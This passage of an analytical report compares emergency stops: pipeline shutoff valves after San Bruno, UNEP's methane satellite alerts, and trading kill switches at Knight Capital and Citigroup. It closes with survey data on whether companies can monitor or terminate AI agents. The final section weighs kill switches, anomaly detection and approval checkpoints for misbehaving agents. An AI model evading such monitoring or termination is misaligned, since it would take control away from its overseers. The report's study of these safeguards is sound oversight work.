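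They did not doubt that the valves work. The National Academies estimated from accident reports and a survey of operators that 35% to 40% of the valves on lines in these areas were already automatic or remote. In the accident reports, remote valves were closed much faster than manual ones. In 21 gas incidents with manual valves, crews took an average of 4 hours and 43 minutes to close them after the operator identified the problem. In the two incidents with remote valves on both sides, closure took 17 and 50 minutes. Two cases are very few, and the long average for manual valves may include small leaks that did not need a quick response. There were more remote-valve cases on hazardous liquid lines, where closure took an average of 97 minutes in eight incidents with manual valves and 30 minutes in 15 with remote ones.

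The committee objected to the cost. By industry estimates that the National Academies collected, refitting a site can cost as little as $30,000, if the operator adds a motor and controls to an existing valve, or more than $10 million, if it has to build a new valve site with power, communications, permits and perhaps land. The expected benefit is the harm that a faster closure would avert, multiplied by the probability that the pipe breaks at that place during the valve's life. That probability is small almost everywhere. The committee argued that in some places the valve would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent, even though a break there would be terrible, and that elsewhere the operator might do more good by spending the same money on finding weak pipe.

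The study's figures allow a rough check. The National Academies put the cost of gas transmission incidents in populated and other high consequence areas between 2010 and 2022 at about $1.02 billion in 2023 dollars, of which San Bruno accounts for about $900 million. These areas contain about 57,000 miles of line. The rules allow at most about 8 miles between valves in a suburb, so each 8-mile stretch needs roughly one valve. Spread evenly, the losses come to about $440,000 per stretch over 40 years, or about $50,000 without San Bruno. A $40,000 refit would pay for itself if it averted about a tenth of the larger sum, but a new $1 million site would not pay for itself at an average location even if it averted all the losses. The estimate puts no separate value on deaths. It also depends almost entirely on how often a disaster like San Bruno happens, and 13 years of data are too few to establish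 that.

This supports the majority's view that one rule for all existing lines would waste money. It also suggests that many of the cheaper refits near homes are worth making, but the committee was not confident that operators would make them. All ten members worried that companies may not fully count the benefits to the public when they decide whether to install the valves. The majority wanted PHMSA to first define vague terms such as "efficient means", require numerical risk models, and audit companies that decide against the valves. If that failed, they said, binding standards might be justified. The tenth member, Gary Kenney, did not expect the existing process to improve enough and proposed alternatives.

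PHMSA's enforcement record gives some support to Kenney's doubts. The National Academies found 1,108 cases from 2018 to 2022 that involved operators' integrity management programmes. In 14 of them, the operator had failed to properly analyse whether the valves were needed, or to install them when its own analysis supported doing so. Inspectors could cite a company for having no analysis, but they had no standard for judging whether a shutdown was fast enough.

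### Why plants trip and older pipelines wait

A trip in a process plant usually acts before the damage, by closing a valve while the tank is still filling, whereas a pipeline valve closes after the pipe has burst, when some of the people it is meant to protect may already be dead. The pipeline valve therefore averts a smaller share of the harm, which weakens the case for paying for it and raises the stopping threshold for using it. The Department of Transportation relied on this argument in 1981 and PG&E in 2006, but both overstated it by treating the fire that follows a blast as if it hardly mattered.

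Plants also have better evidence of danger, because their engineers can put three sensors on one tank and run short cables to a logic solver. PG&E had a few pressure sensors scattered along Line 132, so a fall in pressure could mean a burst pipe, a faulty instrument or the trouble at Milpitas. A false stop can also hurt more people on a pipeline, since it may leave a town without heating, while at a plant the owner loses production. Operators therefore prefer to have a person confirm the danger. US railways do this too, with hot bearing detectors beside the tracks that alert the train's crew but don't apply the brakes.

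The losses also fall on different people. An explosion at a process plant destroys the owner's equipment and endangers its staff, so the owner has strong reasons to prevent one even without a regulator. The pipeline explosion at San Bruno destroyed neighbours' homes. California later fined PG&E $1.4 billion, but a company deciding in 2006 whether to install automatic shutoff valves had to weigh a guaranteed expense against an unlikely fine.

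These problems are worse for older pipelines. Designing a valve into a new line is cheaper than adding one to a line under a built-up street, and the law protects older lines from new standards. Process plants have had some similar protection, because the US version of their standard has let owners keep older safety systems that they have determined to be safe. But a plant owner can refit a few hundred metres of pipe inside its own fence during a planned shutdown, while a pipeline company may have to work at hundreds of sites on other people's land.

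Some pipeline companies have upgraded their valves anyway. DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to upgrade nearly 200 valves over ten years. In 2016 a vehicle crashed into one of its valve stations, and the control room slowed the gas within five minutes by closing a remote valve about 20 miles upstream. DTE then sped up the work and finished about two years early. PG&E installed about 200 automatic or remote valves between 2015 and 2022, bringing its total to about 400. According to the National Academies, it did so under mandates that followed San Bruno.

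## Satellite alerts about methane leaks

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) looks for leaks at oil and gas sites around the world, but it cannot order a repair. It also owns none of the equipment, unlike PG&E, which could have closed its own valves at San Bruno without asking anyone. Since 2023, UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) has used satellites to find large plumes of methane, the main component of natural gas, and has told governments and companies about them. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane stays in the air for only about a decade, so stopping a large leak slows warming quickly.

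### From a satellite image to an email

The satellites measure sunlight reflected off the ground. Methane absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so a plume dims the reflected light only at those wavelengths. As Parson, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data*, analysts use this dimming to calculate how much methane is in the air, and from that amount they estimate how fast the source is releasing it.

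UNEP uses data from 35 satellites, according to the International Energy Agency's guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Some scan wide areas at low resolution and detect regions with persistently high methane, or single plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour. Others have pixels about 30 metres across and can trace a plume to one facility. Software searches each new image for possible plumes, and at least two specialists check every candidate against cloud cover, wind direction and earlier images of the site. Analysts then use databases of oil and gas facilities to identify a likely operator. The software lets analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026).

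UNEP usually emails the government within a week of the detection, with the coordinates, time, estimated emission rate and likely operator. The email goes to a "focal point", an official or organisation that the government has nominated to receive alerts. If there is none, it goes to the country's representative to UNEP. UNEP also writes directly to companies that belong to its voluntary reporting scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0. After 30 days it publishes the detection and says whether anyone replied.

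Publicity is the main pressure UNEP can apply. According to UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions*, the government or operator alone decides whether and how soon to act. Under some proposals, an international AI monitor would face the same limit.

Satellites have trouble detecting methane leaks through cloud or over snow, forest and open water, and they cannot detect the many small leaks that together make up most of the problem. But the leaks they do detect are nearly always real. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which satellite instruments detected leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. False alarms therefore explain very little of the neglect of methane alerts, although they explain much of the neglect of alerts in computer security.

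### Responses and repairs

UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) reported 15 responses to some 1,200 alerts, a rate of just over 1%. In October 2025, S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025) reported the 12% rate and a total of more than 3,500 alerts. UNEP (2026) reported a rate of 13% in June. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) gives the latest count of sources that have stopped or reduced their emissions, which UNEP announced at the COP31 climate conference in November.

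| Reported | Alerts to date | Response rate | Sources confirmed as mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | over 1,200 | just over 1% | about 6 |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |
| November 2026 | not given | not given | 46 |

The response rate is the share of alerts that receive a response, which the 2024 report defines as giving UNEP information about a particular plume. By June 2026, UNEP's definition also required someone to investigate the alert. The rate does not measure repairs, since it includes operators who reply that a release was planned and legal and omits those who fix a valve without telling anyone. News reports have confused responses with action to stop leaks. Ashe News Daily wrote that 15 of the 1,200 alerts had "prompted action", and Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* treated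 the 12% response rate as reflecting 25 emissions cuts, although 25 is only 0.7% of the 3,500 alerts.

If the rates apply to all alerts to date, answered alerts rose from 15 to about 420 and then to about 650, while unanswered alerts rose from about 1,200 to 3,100 and then to 4,350. Better software and more satellites let the same staff send more alerts, but each answer still requires an official and an operator.

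Repairs are easier to judge by source than by alert, because one leaking site can set off dozens of alerts. In *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (2026), Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, who help run the system, counted more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 sources. They had received an explanation for more than 170 of these sources (about 11%) and confirmed effective mitigation at nearly 25 (under 2%). Even the 46 in the November count would be about 3% of 1,500.

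In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. Each year, the leak had the same short-term warming effect as half a million cars. In Nigeria, a company stopped another large leak within about two weeks by replacing faulty equipment. The IEA describes an operator in Kazakhstan who found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam, then quickly repaired it.

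UNEP's estimate of the total benefit is less solid. Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023 before they stopped. UNEP compares the benefit of stopping them to removing a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. Multiplying 1.2 million tonnes by 80 gives 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4 tonnes a car, so the comparison seems to be based on methane that had already escaped. The real benefit is the methane the sources would have released if they hadn't stopped. That could be more than 1.2 million tonnes if most of the leaks would have continued for years, or much less if operators were about to fix them anyway.

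UNEP now wants to help countries raise their response rate to 80% by 2030, a level that only ten had reached by June 2026. A country could meet that target by responding to alerts without repairing any leaks, so the number of confirmed repairs will remain the better measure of progress.

### Why most alerts go unanswered

Often there is nothing to repair by the time an alert arrives. According to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, most of the plumes that governments and companies have explained came from short releases that the rules permit, such as those during planned work or emergencies. For example, an operator may empty a pipe into the air before working on it, and an alert emailed several days later cannot stop that. But if a persistent leak would otherwise run for ten years, repairing it after a month still prevents 99% of the remaining emissions.

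This helps explain why there are so few repairs, but not why there are so few replies, since an operator can easily write back that a release was planned. The explanation also comes from the minority who answered, and those who didn't may have had worse ones. Operators' reports aren't always right, either. In Argentina's Neuquén province, inspectors following up an alert found that a company had released gas unburned, contrary to its initial reports.

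Many alerts never reach anyone whose job is to deal with them. The IEA found that countries with a focal point, a person nominated to handle alerts, responded to alerts about nearly a third of their sources. The 14 notified countries without one responded to 2%, and nine of them had never replied. Nominating a focal point probably helps, but less than this comparison suggests, because governments that care about methane are more likely to nominate one.

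Officials who do want to act may not know whom to call. UNEP infers the operator from public data, which can be wrong, and some governments lack a full list of the facilities on their territory or their operators. If a company denies that a site is its own, the IEA advises officials to contact other operators nearby. Parson and colleagues point out that abandoned wells and mines may have no identifiable owner, which leaves the national government to deal with the leak.

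Inspecting a remote site also takes vehicles, trained staff and often an infrared camera. Some repairs require parts or a plant shutdown, and Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues say larger repairs can take months or years. Yemen's national oil company repaired several leaking valves with the resources it had and began looking for money to repair the rest.

A repair can pay for itself if the operator can sell the gas. At $3 per million British thermal units, a tonne of methane is worth about $150. In November 2024, a well in the Argentine province of Chubut was leaking an estimated 4.2 tonnes an hour, or about $15,000 of gas a day at that price. Its owner repaired it within weeks of an alert. But many oil wells produce gas far from any pipeline, and their operators burn it in a flare. Relighting a flare that has gone out greatly reduces the warming by turning the methane into carbon dioxide,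 but it gives the operator nothing to sell.

Operators gain much less from repairing a leak than the public does. If a government values a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50, a tonne of methane does $4,000 of damage on the 20-year measure, more than 25 times the value of the gas. Operators who consider only their own finances will therefore leave many leaks that the public would want them to repair. This makes a legal duty to act important, but most of these alerts don't impose one. The IEA's guide suggests dealing with the largest leaks within 30 days and the smallest within 90, but it is not binding. The guide also recommends that governments give their focal points clear legal authority to demand information and repairs.

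### Duties attached to outside alerts

Neuquén had that authority because companies there need a permit to release gas. UNEP had sent the same kind of email that other governments ignore. After the inspection, the province gave the company two days to apply for proper authorisation and ten days to stop releasing unburned gas and install a remote ignition system. Within a few weeks, satellite images showed a working flare and no methane plume.

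Factors other than a legal duty can also lead to replies. Yemen's response rate is close to 100%, and its national oil company runs the sites itself, so the state does not have to compel a separate firm. In the United States, the non-profit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies with very large leaks in 13 states. Its chief executive told Colman and colleagues that about half of the recipients responded. He attributed the others' silence to weak or uneven state incentives, a lack of staff and the absence of a national policy. The response rate was still far above UNEP's 13%, perhaps because Carbon Mapper writes to the operators directly and many of them have engineers to send.

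The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed its Super Emitter Program, part of its 2024 methane rules, to add the missing duty to respond to alerts. Approved outside groups could report any release of at least 100 kilograms an hour. EPA would check the report and pass it to the operator, who had five days to start an investigation and 15 to report the result. The operator also had to fix the source if the source violated another part of the rules. EPA could enforce these obligations, so the outside groups needed no authority of their own.

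That programme may end before it has shown results. EPA postponed it in 2025 until January 2027. On 7 October 2026, the agency announced that it would soon propose the next part of its revision of the 2024 rules (EPA, 2026). Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* says this means rescinding the programme. Three weeks after the announcement, President Trump told a rally that he was "officially terminating" his predecessor's methane regulations, which he said would save consumers and producers $45 billion. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, welcomed the change, then still a proposal. California can continue on its own. Its air regulator gets satellite data from Carbon Mapper and can use it to advise companies, check their compliance or take enforcement action.

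The European Union's 2024 methane regulation requires oil, gas and coal companies inside the EU to measure their emissions and to find and repair leaks. The EU cannot order a foreign company to repair a well, so it uses its power as a customer by requiring importers to show how producers monitor and report their emissions. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying monitoring and reporting rules by a year and let member states suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay, and some governments wanted a similar one. Supporters of the delay say the rules could raise prices or reduce supply during the energy crisis that followed the war in Iran. Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the Parliament, told Colman and colleagues that enough compliant gas exists to supply the EU twice over, and that leaks make gas scarcer.

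## Kill switches in automated trading

Banks and brokers use software to decide when, where and at what price to trade. It can send thousands of orders a second and ruin a firm before anyone has worked out what went wrong, whereas a government that receives a methane alert usually has weeks to act on it. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore require automatic limits on orders. The European Union also requires a kill switch, and some lawmakers have since proposed the same requirement for AI developers.

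### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. A software error on the morning of 1 August 2012 cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

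The error arose in SMARS, a program that took each customer order (a "parent" order) and sent it to the exchanges as a series of smaller "child" orders. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

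In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the code onto SMARS's eight servers in stages but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

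Signs of the mistake appeared an hour and a half before trading opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its count of filled shares no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it had to buy back.

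Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up at the open in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no control enforced it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. The firm's main monitoring tool, PMON, did not show the limits or raise alerts. It also had no link to the software that sent orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

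The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now triggered it there too. Knight had given its staff no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff had strong grounds for disconnecting SMARS. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that taking SMARS offline for ten minutes would have cost Knight $5 million in business and averted $100 million in losses. Disconnecting it would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a malfunction was above about 5%, and anyone looking at billions of dollars of unexplained positions could be much surer than that. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they passed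 a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop.

### The market access rule

US law already required controls that should have blocked most of these orders. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, with a first compliance date of 14 July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that are unreasonable in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, says the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so it can't simply trust customers to check their own orders.

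The rule required controls that could block orders before they reached the market, but Knight had only a monitor, PMON, for its total exposure. Its compliance department had nevertheless concluded that the firm met the rule. The department's review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

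Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm, so the prospect of a fine probably gave Knight little extra reason to avoid such an error. The rule was useful to a firm like Knight mainly because it listed the controls the firm needed, but Knight had misunderstood what it required.

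The market access rule covers orders on their way to an exchange but does not require a way to cancel orders already there. In September 2013, US exchanges agreed to build kill switches after a software fault halted trading on Nasdaq for three hours, according to Reuters' *US exchanges to create kill switches following Nasdaq outage*. Nasdaq proposed one the following February, but its members did not have to use it (SEC, 2014). The SEC (2015) later approved another voluntary kill switch for Nasdaq's options market.

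### Cancelling orders, blocking them and halting trading

A kill switch in automated trading cancels orders waiting on an exchange. It differs from a pre-trade limit, which blocks an order before it reaches the exchange, and from a trading halt, which stops everyone from trading.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order on its way to the exchange | Many small orders that each pass the limit |
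| Order cancellation | Orders waiting on the exchange | Positions already held, and new orders from the same software |
| Trading halt | All trading in a share or a market | Positions already held, and errors that barely move prices |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not cancel only the orders from a faulty algorithm.

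The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had cancelled every waiting order and shut SMARS down after ten minutes, it would still have held roughly $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they grew evenly. Selling a large holding quickly pushes its price down, but selling it slowly exposes the firm to price changes for longer. The Commission's regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

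Pre-trade limits avoid this problem when they work, because the firm never makes the trade. The EU regulation requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. But a limit on the size of each order would have done little at Knight, whose 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each. The regulation also requires a throttle, which disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. A well-set throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg early.

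Trading halts respond to price moves, whatever the cause. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. These market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Knight bought some shares while it sold others, so its error would not have triggered a halt based on an index, although 37 of the stocks it traded moved by more than 10%. Other rules pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast.

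Even a very short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in the main futures contract on US shares gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price began to recover. But halts can also hinder a recovery. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds whose prices had fallen well below the value of the shares they held, and made it harder for traders to close the gap by buying.

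European exchanges have their own kill switch under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). They can use it when, for example, a member is technically unable to delete its own orders or erroneous duplicates fill the order book. They can also revoke completed trades if their own systems malfunction.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years after Knight's error, Citigroup's London trading arm had many of the controls that Knight had lacked. It was subject to the algorithmic trading rules that Britain had kept after leaving the EU. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, one of its traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about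 $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked only one of the figures on the screen. That figure should have shown the basket's true value, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1. The figure was therefore −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once without reading the whole list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

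| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader had chosen an algorithm that split the orders into small pieces and spread them over the day, which limited the damage.

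Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire erroneous basket. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the nine-year delay.

Other blocks existed but were too loose. London's limit for a single order was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the error. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders on 2 May. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The increase was reasonable at the time, because the pandemic had made prices so volatile that a 5% threshold would have suspended many legitimate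 orders.

Human monitoring did not make up for the gaps. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its staff phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

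By then the trader had already stopped the sale. They noticed an unexpected $800 million short position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after selling began. The two regulators listed breaches involving limits, testing and monitoring, but not a missing ability to cancel. A faster kill switch might have stopped the selling a minute or two sooner, but most of the delay came before anyone knew that Citigroup was causing the fall.

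The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than it lost from the error. The PRA treated the failings as especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own auditors had also found weaknesses. Citigroup had fixed most of those weaknesses, but it had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. Sending an implausibly large test basket from the trader's screen towards the market could have exposed the missing limit.

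### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

European regulators examined these controls more widely after the flash crash in Nordic markets that coincided with Citigroup's error. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports their finding that most investment firms had pre-trade controls, but that how firms set and managed them varied and was "not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) similarly found that the ten British algorithmic trading firms it covered all had adequate pre-trade controls, but that at some of them nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, compliance staff understood them poorly, or tests covered too few market conditions.

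The FCA reviewed a small sample of ten firms and relied heavily on their self-assessments, although it also requested data from the firms and met with them. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal statements meant to ensure that a firm makes improvements.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds brokers breaking the rule that Knight broke. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted some types of order from price checks, let an exchange choose their limits, or failed to make sure that temporary limit increases expired. FINRA does not give the number of firms at fault, so its findings can't show whether compliance has improved since 2012.

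Limits tend to drift upwards because traders complain at once when a limit blocks a legitimate order, whereas a limit that is too high causes no trouble until someone makes a very large error. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) offers non-binding advice to counter this. Under the briefing, a block counts as hard only if no trader or trading desk can override it, and traders shouldn't be able to evade a block by splitting an order. To override a soft block, a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order. Firms should also compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, the check that Power Peg had lost.

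ESMA's briefing also covers firms that use AI, including generative AI, to produce the signals that their trading software acts on, often without human intervention. A cap on the value of orders is useful here because it works even if nobody understands why the software placed them. Firms still have to choose the cap, and ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

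None of these reviews measures how often the controls stop harmless orders. ESMA expects firms to record how many times each limit is triggered. Those counts would give a partial measure if firms also recorded which blocked orders were harmless.

A false stop contributed to one of Citigroup's earlier trading losses. In May 2018 the bank had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase and sent an order for 2 million shares with no price limit, but they didn't notice that the sale had been rejected until the closing auction was over. The purchase pushed the share price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

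## Surveys of companies that use AI agents

For AI agents, most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own employers, whereas trading regulators could request data from firms and compare the firms' controls with a written rule. Companies that sell security software or AI agents paid for many of these surveys. The surveys define watching and stopping so differently that the gap between the two ranges from 18 percentage points to below zero.

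### Kiteworks' survey of late 2025

Kiteworks published the best-known figures behind the claim that companies can watch their AI agents but not stop them. In the last quarter of 2025 it surveyed 225 leaders in security, IT, compliance and risk, 97% of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It classed three of the controls they reported as ways to watch agents and three as ways to stop them.

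| Control | Share with it in place | How Kiteworks counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval checkpoints | 59% | Watching |
| Continuous monitoring | 58% | Watching |
| Data minimisation | 56% | Watching |
| Input validation | 46% | Neither |
| Network isolation | 45% | Stopping |
| Kill switch | 40% | Stopping |
| Purpose binding | 37% | Stopping |

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the data it needs, and input validation means checking what it receives. On average, the three watching controls were 17 points more common than the three stopping controls.

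Much of that difference comes from how the controls are grouped. Approval checkpoints can stop an action, and data minimisation limits what an agent can reach. If both count as stopping controls, monitoring is the only control left in the other group, at 58%, and the five stopping controls average 47%. The gap shrinks to 11 points, and the most common of the seven controls is then one that can block an action. A checkpoint still doesn't replace a kill switch, because it doesn't stop the steps an agent is allowed to take without approval.

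The 58% may also overstate how many companies would notice a misbehaving agent. In the same report, Kiteworks says that 60% of organisations lacked anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour by AI. The other 40% had it, the same share that had a kill switch. At least 18% of respondents therefore had continuous monitoring without anomaly detection. Presumably they collected logs and relied on someone to read them.

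Kiteworks also reads too much into a missing kill switch when it says that 60% of organisations can't terminate a misbehaving agent. A company without a kill switch may still be able to revoke the agent's passwords or shut down its server, though probably more slowly. Many respondents also had few agents to terminate. Every organisation surveyed had agents on its roadmap, but only 33% had or planned agents that carry out workflows autonomously. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% lacked a kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies.

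### The survey of 2026

Kiteworks surveyed 459 professionals in the second quarter of 2026 and got much lower figures. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026) reports 31% for behavioural monitoring of AI, 30% for approval checkpoints and 26% for purpose binding. For kill switches, it gives 30% in the summary and 21% in the main findings.

Kill switches were one point less common than monitoring if the 30% figure is right, or ten points less common if the 21% figure is right. Even the larger gap is much smaller than the 18-point gap in the first survey, because few organisations reported monitoring either.

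A note beside one of the charts may explain the two figures. It defines the 30% as organisations with a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent, and says Kiteworks measured automatic termination separately. The main findings describe the other 79% as having no automated mechanism, so perhaps 30% have a procedure and 21% have software that can carry it out. But Kiteworks calls both the kill switch and never reconciles the figures. A shorter edition, Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), repeats both figures.

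Other figures conflict as well:

- Kiteworks gives the share of organisations that can't produce a complete record of an AI system's data access within one business day as both 50% and 73%.
- It reports that 33% send AI access logs to a central security system but only 29% generate such logs, which is impossible. Kiteworks admits this one and suggests that respondents misread the question.
- The full report says 44% of organisations have included AI systems in their inventory of sensitive data. The shorter edition says 44% have not.

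Kiteworks says it used AI to analyse the data and help write the text. Whether or not that caused the errors, a difference of a few points between two controls in this report means very little.

The report also contains a much larger gap, between "detection capabilities" at 82% and automated response at 48%. Kiteworks doesn't define either term, and the same chart includes figures on file-transfer software, so these numbers may describe general security and have little to do with agents. The 48% figure also leaves out responses carried out by people.

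### Why the two surveys don't show a trend

The results of the Kiteworks surveys most likely differ because Kiteworks asked different people different questions. Kiteworks instead concludes that companies fell further behind, because the share without a kill switch rose from 60% to 70% or 79%. But the share monitoring their AI fell from 58% to 31%, so by the same reasoning more than a quarter of organisations stopped monitoring in about six months. That is hard to believe, especially as 43% of the 2026 respondents named AI security and governance as their top investment priority.

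In its first survey, Kiteworks asked about "continuous monitoring", a requirement that a company can meet by keeping logs. In its second, it asked about anomaly detection and behavioural monitoring, which are more demanding. It also defined a kill switch more strictly in the second survey, at least for the 30% figure, by requiring a formal, documented capability.

The 2025 and 2026 respondents also came from different places. In 2025, 57% of the Australian organisations surveyed had a kill switch, the highest share of any group Kiteworks listed. In 2026, at least half of the respondents were European, and at most 6% could have been Australian.

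The denominator affects the comparison even more. Only 64% of the 2026 respondents had deployed AI, but Kiteworks generally calculated its percentages from all 459. If nobody without AI reported a kill switch, the 30% figure becomes 47% of those with AI, and the 21% figure becomes 33%. The first survey's figure was 40%, though it also included organisations at an early stage. The data are therefore consistent with a rise, a fall or no change.

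For detection, Kiteworks compares the 2025 figure for anomaly detection with the 2026 figure for behavioural monitoring, which is fairer than using continuous monitoring. Detection fell from 40% to 31% and kill switches fell from 40% to 30%, so in both surveys about as many organisations could stop an agent as could notice unusual behaviour. The 21% figure would again show a gap in 2026, but not in 2025.

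### The forecast for the end of 2026

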